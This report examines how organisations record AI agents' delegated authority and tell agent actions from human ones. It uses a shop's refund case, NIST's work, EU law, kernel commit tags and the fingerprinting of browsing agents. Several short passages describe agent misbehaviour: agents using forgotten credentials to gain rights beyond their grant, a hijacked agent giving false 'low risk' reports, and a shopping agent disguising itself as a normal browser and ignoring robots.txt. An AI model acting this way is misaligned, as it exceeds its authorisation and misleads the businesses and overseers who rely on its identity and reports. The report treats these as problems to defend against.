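In the token, the outermost actor is making the current request, and earlier actors are nested inside it. Maria authorised the assistant, which brought in the fraud-check agent. Maria is the subject because the request uses her right to read claims, but she is not the fraud-check agent's principal. The token does not record the service contract under which the contractor works for the shop, so the log still needs a separate column for the principal.

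Authority should shrink each time one party delegates it to another. If *A* is what the delegating party may do and *P* is what the receiving agent may do at all, the new authority *A′* must satisfy *A′* ⊆ *A* ∩ *P*. The limit *P* protects against a party carelessly delegating too much. The service contract rules out payments, so the fraud-check agent could not make one even if the assistant tried to pass on all its authority.

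| Holder | Authority | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | read all claims, change customer records, prepare refunds, pay up to 1,000 euros | when she changes jobs |
| Refund assistant | read all claims, prepare refunds, pay up to 1,000 euros | 09:24:00 |
| Fraud-check agent | read claim 7731 | 09:15:04 |

An attacker who took over the fraud-check agent holding this token could read one customer's file for a minute. The attacker could also make the agent answer "low risk", because limiting an agent's access doesn't ensure that its reports are true.

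Under RFC 8693, the server decides whether authority shrinks, and services should consider only the current actor when they decide on a request, treating earlier actors as information. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the common login standard, is stricter. Services must validate the whole chain, and no step may grant more authority than the delegator holds. It also recommends time limits and allows a cap on the chain's length. The stricter rule is better for the shop because, if the shop learned that the assistant had been compromised, it could refuse every request that had passed through the assistant, even if the assistant was no longer the current actor.

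In both versions, trust in the chain depends on who signs it. In the example, the shop's own server issued the token, so the shop can believe the nested names. If the contractor's server had issued it, the shop would have only the contractor's signature as evidence for the whole history. Otsuka and colleagues find that no widely deployed token format carries a delegation chain that others can verify cryptographically.

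### What a dropped chain costs

Building the chain takes extra work at every hop, and there are several shortcuts.

| Shortcut | What the refund system logs | What an investigator cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| The fraud-check agent uses the assistant's token | Maria and the assistant | that the contractor was involved |
| It uses one key for all the contractor's programs | the contractor | which agent read the claim, and at whose request |
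| It exchanges the token without an actor token | Maria | that any agent was involved |

With any of these shortcuts, the refund system's log won't show which claims version 5.1 read, so the shop can't use it to find and recheck them after discovering the false refund. The first shortcut, forwarding tokens, is also a security problem because the tokens can be stolen at every hop, Thakker told Help Net Security. He also warns that a proxy that attaches a credential to any request an agent makes could become a confused deputy.

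A dropped delegation chain leaves traces. The same token may arrive from two companies' networks, Maria's name may appear in the log while she is on holiday, or the contractor's key may be used to read claims that the assistant never asked to have checked.

### Transaction tokens and signed credentials

Under the IETF's draft, a company's token service issues a short-lived signed *transaction token* for an incoming request. The token contains a transaction number, the user's identity and the details of the request, and every program that works on the request passes it along. If the details include claim 7731 and 4,800 euros, an agent hijacked halfway cannot redirect the money to a different claim without invalidating the signature. An investigator can also use the transaction number to gather all log entries for one refund. NIST describes the draft as an attempt to carry authorisation through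 chains of people and agents and to narrow it along the way. The draft only covers programs within one trust domain, so the shop would still need a token exchange when it calls the contractor.

Verifiable credentials suit two sides that share no login server. The shop signs a statement that the assistant may request fraud checks until the end of the month. The assistant then signs a second statement for the fraud-check agent and attaches the first. Anyone who receives both can check each signature separately, so this chain does not depend on the last issuer being honest. But every recipient needs to know which signers to accept, and every holder along the chain must protect a key.

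South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, say such a grant should let an outsider verify that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the action. Their design builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect and uses three tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and records the agent's permissions. The user can be identified by something as weak as an email account or as strong as a state-backed digital identity.

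The delegation token can also describe what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that logs into a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and opens all the records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the other records and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the credential had identified the agent as text-only, the portal could have asked for a human to watch the video. The shop could have the same problem if customers sent photographs of damaged parcels to an agent that reads only text.

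They also propose translating permissions from everyday language into access rules that people can audit. Maria might write, "Handle ordinary refunds, but ask me about anything unusual." The software would have to turn "unusual" into something a payment system can check, such as a refund above a set amount or a customer's third claim in a month. Maria should see the rule before it takes effect, because she may have meant something else.

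### NIST's project

NIST has not yet said which of these mechanisms organisations should use. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf, tie an agent's identity to a human's, and trace its actions back to a human authorisation. They proposed to start with agents inside companies, such as office assistants, security agents and agents that write and deploy software, and to leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

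Most of the roughly 650 responses came with dozens of pages of attachments, according to *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Biometric Update's report on a conference of the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards. In its response, Spruce Systems (2026), a vendor of digital credentials, objects to the friction of asking for OAuth consent at each interaction and proposes giving the agent's runtime environment an identity and a set of capabilities. This would reduce interruptions, but everyone who can start an agent in that environment could use the same capabilities, so the record would still need to name the person who started the agent.

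NIST followed in August with the post on bad habits that it had found in the comments and in talks with industry. Besides credential sharing, the post deals with four others:

- *Static keys.* A long-lived key does not prove who is using it, and people leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.
- *Broad access.* An agent tries several routes to its goal and may use data or tools that nobody expected. It may also find forgotten credentials and use them to gain further rights.
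- *Local user accounts.* A coding agent on a developer's laptop often runs under the developer's account, so it impersonates the developer and has all of his access. The company also struggles to keep a central register of such agents. NIST suggests running them in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine.
- *Too much reliance on human approval.* Apart from approval fatigue, an agent that may ask its user questions can also ask for a password. NIST points to approved "flight plans", in which the user agrees to a series of steps in advance.

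The post gives no figures on how common these habits are. Most of its remedies already exist, which supports NIST's view that organisations can begin with current standards.

NIST then published a summary of the comments. According to Biometric Update, Galluzzo said at the conference that more respondents wanted to develop existing standards further than to replace them. He also said the project would now cover consumer agents.

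*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a NIST post published in October, sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide with example implementations.

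### Why consumer agents are harder

The shop employs Maria, issues the assistant's credential and runs the refund system, so it can forbid password sharing and switch off the accounts of anyone who ignores the ban. Suppose the customer in claim 7731 also used an agent, rented from a company the shop has never heard of, and gave it his shop password so it could fill in the claim form. The shop would see a normal login. It would have no contract with the agent's operator and could not make the customer register the agent.

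NIST also notes that businesses have little or no control over the identity of consumer agents and may be unable to tell them from humans, especially when customers share their passwords. FIDO is working on ways to give an agent its own login, bound to the user, but the work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one. Shops have some influence over this, because customers who can authorise an agent with two clicks in their account settings have less reason to hand over their passwords.

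Disputes are harder too, because it is unclear what the customer agreed to. At the FIDO conference, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. Frances Zelazny of the identity firm Prove, on the same panel, objected that cards are not strongly bound to an identity, Biometric Update reports. A customer who pays by card may therefore get his money back without anyone establishing whether he, his agent or a thief placed the order.

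### What governments can verify

Public services face the consumer problem on a national scale, and some already use agents. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* mentions an Abu Dhabi service that renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire, and a Ukrainian one that issues income certificates through a chat. At a webinar on 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated how well existing public infrastructure helps services answer the questions they should ask before letting an agent act.

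| Question | Rating | The same question in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the action? | strong | Did Tomas himself press the button? |
| On whose behalf does the agent act? | partial | Does the assistant act for Maria? |
| May this person represent the company? | weak | May Maria commit the shop's money? |
| Does this action lie within the agent's authority? | to be built | Does grant 118 cover 4,800 euros? |

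The ratings are a specialist's judgement about government services in general, and individual countries will differ. The order is still plausible, because national ID systems are built to establish who someone is, and few record what that person has allowed a program to do. The last question is the easiest of the four for the shop, because its own refund system stores the limit, but a tax office that receives a declaration from a stranger's agent has no such record.

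Under Eichholtzer's proposal, every grant would name the principal, the agent or person who will act, and the grantor, who gives the permission. It would also list what the actor may do and within what limits, and show whether several people have to act together, whether the actor can pass the authority on, and whether the grant is still in force. Maria's token lacks several of these details. It has no separate grantor, which is harmless while Maria grants her own authority, but when a mother authorises an agent for her child, the mother is the grantor and the child is the principal. The token also does not record that a large refund needs Tomas as well as Maria, or whether the assistant may delegate to a second agent.

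A service can check a grant in three ways, according to Biometric Update. It can hold the record itself. It can query an official source, as Finnish services do when they use the state's Suomi.fi system to check whether someone may act for another person or a company. Or it can accept signed evidence such as a verifiable credential, which Eichholtzer compares to a sealed letter of authority that works even without a connection. An offline service cannot check whether a grant has been revoked, so offline checks suit small or reversible transactions better than large payments.

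The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, wants common rules before countries build incompatible systems. In July 2026 it launched a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, backed by 54 governments. More than 400 people took part in the launch, including representatives of 48 companies. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs the group, wants to avoid a repeat of human digital identity, which still works poorly across borders after years of effort. The group can't issue binding standards, but it passes its reports to the ITU's security study group or to other standards bodies, which can turn them into standards. Participation is free, and governments can submit one-page descriptions of services in which they want to use agents. The first in-person meeting was scheduled for 30 November in Paris, followed by meetings in Geneva in January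 2027 and Dubai in May.

Eichholtzer advises governments not to wait for the group. They can map the registers they already have, decide who issues and revokes authority, and test one transaction, from granting authority to withdrawing it. The test would also show whether the fourth check is missing mainly for technical reasons or because laws don't define the authority.

### What binding costs in privacy

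The ITU and World Bank proposals raise the question of whether every agent should have to carry its principal's name. Chan and colleagues give three reasons for linking agents to legal identities. Linking discourages misuse, since one person can otherwise hide behind many anonymous agents. It encourages people to deal with agents, much as identity checks on drivers reassure ride-sharing passengers. It also helps courts, because the link is evidence that an agent made a contract for a particular party.

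If agents had to present their users' legal identity at every site, most of the people harmed would have done nothing wrong. Someone can now look up a disease or a divorce lawyer without giving a name, but she would lose that privacy if she delegated the search to an agent. Sites could then track her by name as well as by her agent's ID, and each site would hold another list of names that thieves could steal.

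A naming rule would also shut some people out. Some have no official digital identity, and others have one that a foreign service may not accept. Eichholtzer wants a non-digital route for people who cannot or do not want to use agents. South and colleagues expect that identity checks under Australia's age limit for social media may block agents altogether, even those acting for verified adults.

Chan and colleagues avoid part of this conflict by separating the link from its publication. An agent can be bound to a person while the site learns only that some real person is responsible. *Selective disclosure* is a way to do this with signed credentials. In the common form, it works as follows:

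1. An issuer, such as a bank, lists statements about the customer: his name, his address, that he is an adult, that the bank has verified him.
2. It adds a different random number to each statement, computes a hash of each pair, and signs the list of hashes.
3. The customer's agent gives the shop the signed list, together with the one statement "verified by the bank" and its random number.
4. The shop computes the hash of that pair, finds it in the list and checks the bank's signature. The other hashes reveal nothing, because without the random numbers the shop cannot test guesses against them.

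If the customer's agent shows the same signed list to two shops, they can still compare copies and find that they have the same customer. To prevent this, the bank can issue a batch of lists, each with fresh random numbers, so that the agent uses each list only once. More advanced schemes let the agent prove that it has a valid signature without showing the signature.

If a shop knows only that a bank has verified a customer, it cannot identify him after a fraud. A *pseudonym that can be opened* lets the bank reveal his name under set conditions. The bank gives the customer's agent a different pseudonym for each shop, say K-5512 for this one, and keeps a list linking them to his name. The shop can recognise K-5512 when he makes another claim, but cannot use it to track him at other shops. If the shop finds out that a parcel he reported missing had arrived, it sends the bank the delivery record.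 The bank checks the evidence against conditions it published beforehand, such as a court order or a documented false claim above 1,000 euros. If they are met, it releases his name and informs him, and he can object.

This arrangement moves the risk to the bank. It may learn every shop that the customer's agent visits, and a thief could steal the whole list or a government could demand it. Two organisations can each hold half of the key, so that neither can open the list alone. That protects against one dishonest employee, but not against a state with power over both. The conditions for opening a pseudonym also have to be narrow. If any complaint is enough, a shop with a grudge against a customer can unmask him.

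Chan and colleagues ask for the ability to link an agent to a legal identity, but not necessarily for a duty to do so. The requirement can therefore depend on what the agent does. An agent that looks up opening hours needs no link to anyone, while one that claims 4,800 euros should have at least a pseudonym that can be opened to reveal who is behind it. The contractor sells its services to businesses and has little need for anonymity, so the shop can insist on its name.

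## Recording which steps a human took and which an AI took

A delegation token shows the refund system that the assistant acts for Maria, but not how much of a decision came from the assistant and how much from the people around it. Marking each log entry "human" or "AI" is the simplest way to record this, but either label would be misleading for the 4,800-euro refund. The assistant proposed the refund and sent the money, but it could not have paid without Tomas's click.

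Many organisations could not set even this flag reliably. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals, conducted in January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It found that 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish AI agents' actions from human ones. That figure covers everyone except the 32% who said they could do so "very clearly", so it includes any who chose a weaker form of yes. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

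In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it, though only 25% agreed strongly. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a company may be able to reconstruct an event in an investigation even if its log doesn't show who acted. Agents use shared service accounts in 43% of the organisations and run under a human user's identity in 31% (respondents could choose several answers). In those cases, the account name in the log cannot show whether a person or an agent acted.

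### An event record for the refund

The second refund log already separates proposing, approving and executing. A fuller record also names who *initiated* the step and who *edited* the proposal, and it keeps what the approver saw. For claim 7731 it could look like this (all entries are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Initiated | claim form sent from the customer's account, 08:51:40; person or agent: unknown |
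| Principal and authority | Maria; grant 118 |
| Advice | fraud-check agent, version 5.1, 09:14:09: "low risk" |
| Proposed | refund assistant, version 2.3, 09:14:11: pay 4,800 euros |
| Edited | no changes |
| Shown to the approver | claim number, customer's name, amount, "low risk"; copy of the message saved |
| Further evidence offered | link to the claim file, not opened |
| Message open | 09:14:12 to 09:14:15 |
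| Approved | Tomas, own login, 09:14:15 |
| Executed | refund assistant, version 2.3, 09:14:16 |

The shop cannot tell whether the customer filled in the form himself, so the first field needs an "unknown" option. If the software entered "human" whenever it found no sign of an agent, the log would soon contain many agent actions labelled as human.

The saved message matters because the claim file will change. Once the shop knows that the parcel arrived, someone will add that to the file, and an investigator who reads the file after that may wonder how Tomas missed it. The saved message shows that he saw four items, one of which was another program's opinion. Tomas clicked four seconds after the proposal and had the message open for only three of those seconds.

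The refund system and the messaging service should write these fields themselves. If the assistant reported its own part, a fault in the assistant could also corrupt the record of what the assistant did. The two systems can take the agents' names from the chain of actors in the token.

### Making later changes visible

After a costly mistake, somebody may want to improve the record. A *hash chain* makes such changes visible. With each record *r*, the log stores a code *h*, which is a hash of that record and the code before it:

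*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

*H* is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the two texts. If an employee changes "not opened" to "opened" in the record of claim 7731, the record no longer matches its code. If he also replaces that code, the next record's code no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

An employee who controls the whole server can change a record and recompute every code after it. The shop therefore sends the latest code to an outsider, such as a timestamping service, every hour. The employee can then make unnoticed changes only to records added since the last code was sent. To protect the approval, Tomas's device can sign a digest of the message he saw, including the amount.

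A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every action. The shop can find missing records by checking that each refund on its bank statement has a log entry. It also has to be able to delete customers' personal data, which it can do without breaking the chain if it stores the messages elsewhere and logs only a digest of each message combined with a random number.

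### Commit trailers in software

Most programmers record who changed what in Git, a program that stores each set of changes as a *commit* with a message. Some coding agents add a *trailer*, a line in a fixed format at the end of the message, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude", to show that they took part. Git does not check whether the line is true. A developer can also sign a commit cryptographically, but the signature proves only that someone with the key signed the commit, including its trailer.

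A setting often determines whether the trailer appears. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that users and administrators of Cursor, another coding agent, can switch its trailer off. In Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, the default for naming the Copilot assistant as co-author changed in three consecutive releases. A drop in Copilot trailers from one month to the next may therefore reflect an editor update rather than a change in how people work.

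A missing trailer is weak evidence of human work. Horikawa and colleagues cite an analysis of 6,618 *pull requests* (proposals to add a batch of commits to a project) that a research dataset had labelled as human. Of these, 5.0% contained explicit traces of an agent. They also describe a proposal to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion. None of the commits had an agent's signature, and nothing in the record settles the dispute. Software can estimate from a commit's content whether an agent wrote it, but Horikawa and colleagues conclude that this cannot replace attribution recorded when the commit is made.

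### The Linux kernel's two labels

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried to separate AI assistance from responsibility for the result. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line. A contributor uses this line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code, and only a human can legally do that. The human must also review all AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for it.

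Until October 2026 the same page also asked for a second line, "Assisted-by". The line originally named the agent and its model version. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", because the full form gave companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. Someone replied on the mailing list that keeping the version would let the project find the affected commits if a court ruled against a particular model in a copyright case, or if a model turned out to favour a certain kind of security flaw. They did not guess whether it would ever prove useful for either purpose. The project soon put the shorter form in its documentation. The shop's refund log is private, so advertising is no reason to leave out the version there.

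Like the "human or AI" flag, the short tag didn't show how much the AI had done. Brauner quotes one developer in the discussion who listed what the tag could cover, from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". According to Chehab's reply (2026) in a related thread, Konstantin Ryabitsev had taught his agent to add the tasks it had done, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". Brauner preferred to drop the general rule and let each part of the kernel set its own.

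On 8 October the kernel's Maintainers Summit agreed to abolish the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports the figures behind the decision, which come from the news site LWN. Of 18,533 changesets in the development of version 7.3, 1,884 (about 10%) had the tag. One maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors now used language models. That guess counts people rather than changes, but few at the summit seem to have believed that the tag covered most AI-assisted work. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash.

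Required disclosure could hardly be enforced. Another developer on the list pointed out that a contributor can deny having used AI, and that even strong signs of it are not definite proof. Laurent Pinchart, who wanted to keep some form of required disclosure, argued that a rule makes the project's expectations clear even if some people cheat. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and still leads it, replied that he expects people to understand their code, whatever tools they use.

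The current documentation no longer mentions the tag, though the ban on sign-offs by AI remains. A separate page of the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, asks contributors to say in the cover letter or changelog which tools they used and which parts those tools affected. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, the proposal to drop the tag would leave this page unchanged. A participant in the kernel discussion, quoting LWN, noted that Kubernetes, a project for running software across many servers, similarly requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to list an AI as co-author.

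People are more likely to use the sign-off correctly than the assistance tag, because a missing sign-off is easy to see and a named person has to answer for a false one. The tag relied on people remembering to add it and gave them no benefit for doing so. A company can avoid that problem by having its own systems add the label, as the refund system does in the example.

### Order flags in financial markets

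Traders have had to label automated decisions for years, under rules that carry penalties. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges in Chicago and New York, requires a manual or automated indicator on electronic orders. An order is manual if a person types it in and sends it, and automated if a computer generates or routes it without human intervention. An order that a person hands to an algorithm to carry out counts as automated. CME's Rule 576 also forbids entering orders under another person's user ID.

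In the European Union, investment firms report their transactions to a regulator, and Delegated Regulation 2017/590 sets out the fields. One field identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and another identifies the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. People are identified by, for example, a national identity number. The firm chooses the identifier for an algorithm, which must be unique to a particular set of code or trading strategy. For the refund, the equivalent entries would be Tomas for the decision and the assistant for the execution.

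The two fields are better than CME's single flag, but they still have no place for the proposer. If a person and an algorithm both took part in the execution, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. A regulator reading the report sees only that one and may not realise the other was involved.

| Entry | What it establishes | Who answers for a false entry |
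|---|---|---|
| Co-Authored-By trailer | that the commit message contains this line | no one, unless the project has its own rule |
| Signed-off-by line | that someone certified the code under this name | the person who signed |
| CME indicator | that the sender declared the order manual or automated | the participants responsible for the order, whom the exchange can discipline |
| EU decision-maker fields | that the firm held this person or algorithm responsible | the investment firm |

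All four are declarations. The financial ones are more credible because a regulator can demand the firm's internal records and compare them with what it reported. A regulated firm also has more to lose by lying than an anonymous contributor to a software project does.

### Work that people and agents revise in turn

In one study that Horikawa and colleagues cite, 45.1% of the accepted pull requests that Claude Code had written underwent further changes, such as bug fixes and edits to match the project's conventions. Another study found that human developers made most of the later changes to files that agents had generated. The label on the original commit therefore becomes less accurate over time. Git can show who last changed each line, but if a developer corrects one word in a line that an agent wrote, it attributes the whole line to the developer.

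People also shape an agent's work without editing it. A third study found that developers intervened more often by guiding agents and enforcing conventions than by editing the code. If a developer tells an agent three times to rewrite a function and then accepts the fourth version, comparing the files won't reveal her input. Under the kernel guidelines, contributors should record such input by including their prompts if a few produced most of the code, or by summarising a longer session.

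The guidelines also exempt small changes, namely spelling corrections, the completion of names and mechanical renaming, but they cover a file that an assistant generated and a person then cleaned up by hand. This exemption is sensible for reviewers with little time, but for payments, the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

Suppose, in a variation of the refund case, that Maria proposes a refund of 480 euros. The assistant reads the invoice, concludes that she has left out a zero, and changes the amount to 4,800. A count of characters would credit Maria with nearly all of the proposal. A record of versions shows what happened:

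| Version | Actor | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria | proposes 480 euros |
| 2 | refund assistant, version 2.3 | changes 480 to 4,800; reason given: invoice total |
| 3 | Tomas | approves version 2 |

Each approval has to refer to one version of the refund. If the assistant changed the amount after Tomas approved it, the payment system should ask him again. The reason in the second row is the assistant's own account, so an investigator would still have to check the invoice.

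### When approval is only a click

Baron found that 53% of organisations use human approval or review for high-impact or sensitive actions by agents. In a different Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and have a person review riskier ones, while another 24% keep a person involved in most tasks.

NIST compares *approval fatigue*, in which people who get too many requests approve them reflexively, to an attack called MFA bombing. In that attack, a thief who has someone's password triggers repeated login prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop.

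Hospital software has long interrupted doctors with warnings, so medicine has some measurements of how people respond to repeated alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same visit. Tomas's case differs because he gets on with his work by approving a request rather than dismissing it. The result supports the idea that repetition reduces attention, but the shop can't use it to work out how many requests a manager can handle.

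The shop can look for the same effect in its own log. The following figures for Tomas are invented:

| Measure | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per working day | 6 | 40 |
| Median time with the message open | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Requests for which he opened the claim file | 71% | 4% |
| Requests rejected | 5% | 0.4% |
| Planted false claims rejected | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, Tomas could read 12 words in three seconds. That is enough time to read the amount and "low risk", but not to check the claim. Time alone can still be misleading, because he may have read the file earlier in another program, and a longer time may only mean that he left a message open while he made coffee.

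The rejection rate could also have fallen because the assistant has improved since March, in which case a manager would be right to approve nearly everything. The shop can test this with the planted claims, which it knows are false. Tomas now misses nine in ten of them, so a better assistant cannot be the only reason for the lower rejection rate. Ten cases are few, but a fall from eight caught to one is too large to put down to chance. The payment system has to block the planted claims even if he approves them.

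A log like this makes it easy to blame Tomas, who did not choose to receive 40 requests a day. At 52 seconds each, they would take him about 35 minutes, compared with five minutes in March. The shop could plan for that time, or send him fewer requests by letting the assistant handle some types of refund alone. Forcing him to wait 30 seconds before the button worked would lengthen the recorded times but might not improve his attention.

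### What it costs to admit that an AI is acting

The kernel contributors who feared a backlash had some reason to. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had about 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by cheating the other. Each partner was either a person or a program, and the researchers told some players the truth about which it was and misled others. When players thought the program was human, it was better than humans at getting them to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when they knew it was a program.

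The effect can be much larger where money is at stake. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot sold as much as experienced staff when it did not reveal that it was a chatbot. Revealing this at the start of the call reduced purchases by more than 79.7%. Both experiments predate today's agents, and people who now use such systems every day may react less strongly. The sales calls were also unsolicited, and customers may welcome any reason to hang up on such a call, whereas someone seeking a refund has a reason to stay on the line.

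People who admit to using AI in their own work are also trusted less than people who do not mention it, as *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found across 13 experiments. Those who kept quiet and were then exposed by someone else lost even more trust. Silence therefore protects trust only if the AI use goes undiscovered, and the kernel discussion suggests that it probably will.

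These results are a reason not to rely on people or companies to label AI steps when the label would hurt them. They also support keeping the internal record separate from what others see. The shop can log every step the assistant takes, but it doesn't have to name the assistant at the top of each email unless the law requires it to tell the customer.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest during the first interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, so the shop itself may be the provider. If the assistant chats with the customer about his parcel, the customer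 must be told that it is an AI. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The Act's rules on logs and human oversight apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These rules were also due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

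From then on, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Providers and *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not generally require logs to separate human steps from AI steps. The closest requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, where the log must identify the people who verified the result.

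The Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A log showing that a manager approves 40 requests a day, at three seconds each, would weaken a company's claim to meet this standard.

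The refund assistant is probably not a high-risk system. Refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud. But the shop could create a high-risk system by accident if it used AI to analyse the approval log and judge how well Tomas works, because the list includes monitoring and evaluating employees.

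## Detecting AI actions that are not declared

The shop can log the steps of its own assistant but not those of a customer's agent. If that agent uses the customer's login and doesn't declare itself, the shop can only infer its presence from the visit. A *behavioural fingerprint* is a pattern in an actor's actions or output that lets an observer infer what kind of actor it is without its cooperation.

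### Declaration is voluntary

Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its web requests, but its operator decides whether to use it. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) names four agents that do not use Web Bot Auth: Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern. All four are *browsing agents*, which operate a web browser for their users. An agent that does use Web Bot Auth can still leave some requests unsigned.

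Websites can also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages automated visitors should not visit, but nothing enforces it. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, cite several studies in which AI companies' bots did not follow these files. They also cite a report by the network company Cloudflare that Perplexity, which makes Comet, got around such files by posing as ordinary users.

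Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing the agent in its Comet browser of shopping in customers' accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer has that customer's permissions and need not identify itself. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco provisionally sided with Amazon, reasoning that the customers had given Comet permission to access their accounts but Amazon had not. An appeals court soon put her order on hold.

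Airlines also disagree about whether to allow agents. United banned unauthorised agents in November 2026, while Delta permits agents. A ban like United's can be enforced only against agents that declare themselves or that the website detects.

### Seven browsing agents on a test website

Detection is hard because many browsing agents use the same browser software as people, and some run on the user's own computer and internet connection. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether agents can be detected by how they use a page. They built a website that recorded each visitor's actions and had seven agents book a flight, shop online and reply in a forum. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern.

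Each agent made 1,000 attempts across the three tasks. Every attempt had its own random web address, so the researchers knew who produced each recording. For comparison, 56 students did each task three times on their own computers. The paper reports 546 human trials, although this procedure would give only 504.

The researchers used the recordings to compute 418 browser features, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, and 50 behavioural features that describe typing, scrolling and mouse movement. They trained a classifier on 80% of the trials to sort visitors into eight classes, one for each of the seven agents and one for humans, and tested it on the rest.

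Three measures describe how well such a classifier performs. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly. *Recall* is the share of real cases that it flags. The *F1 score* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

| Features | F1, all three tasks in training | F1, tested on a task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
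| Browser only | 0.82 | not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser features did worst because several agents took on the properties of the computer they ran on. On the same Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical fingerprints. The classifier labelled all three as Atlas, which the researchers had run only on Macs. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students had used their own machines. A customer who runs an agent on his own laptop could well have the same screen size, fonts and time zone as his agent, and Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that such overlaps don't occur.

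Behaviour separated the visitors much better. The agents produced no mouse movement between clicks, and the pointer just appeared on the next button. Some agents pasted whole texts into a field. Manus typed, but averaged 1.4 milliseconds between keys, while the students typed far more slowly and less regularly. Unexpectedly, ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students.

These habits depend on the page. The behavioural classifier's F1 score fell to 0.63 when the researchers trained it on shopping and the forum and tested it on the flight form. Adding the browser features prevented most of the loss. A shop that wanted to use such a detector would therefore have to collect recordings on its own claim form. It would also have to wait, because the combined classifier took about a minute of activity to reach its best performance.

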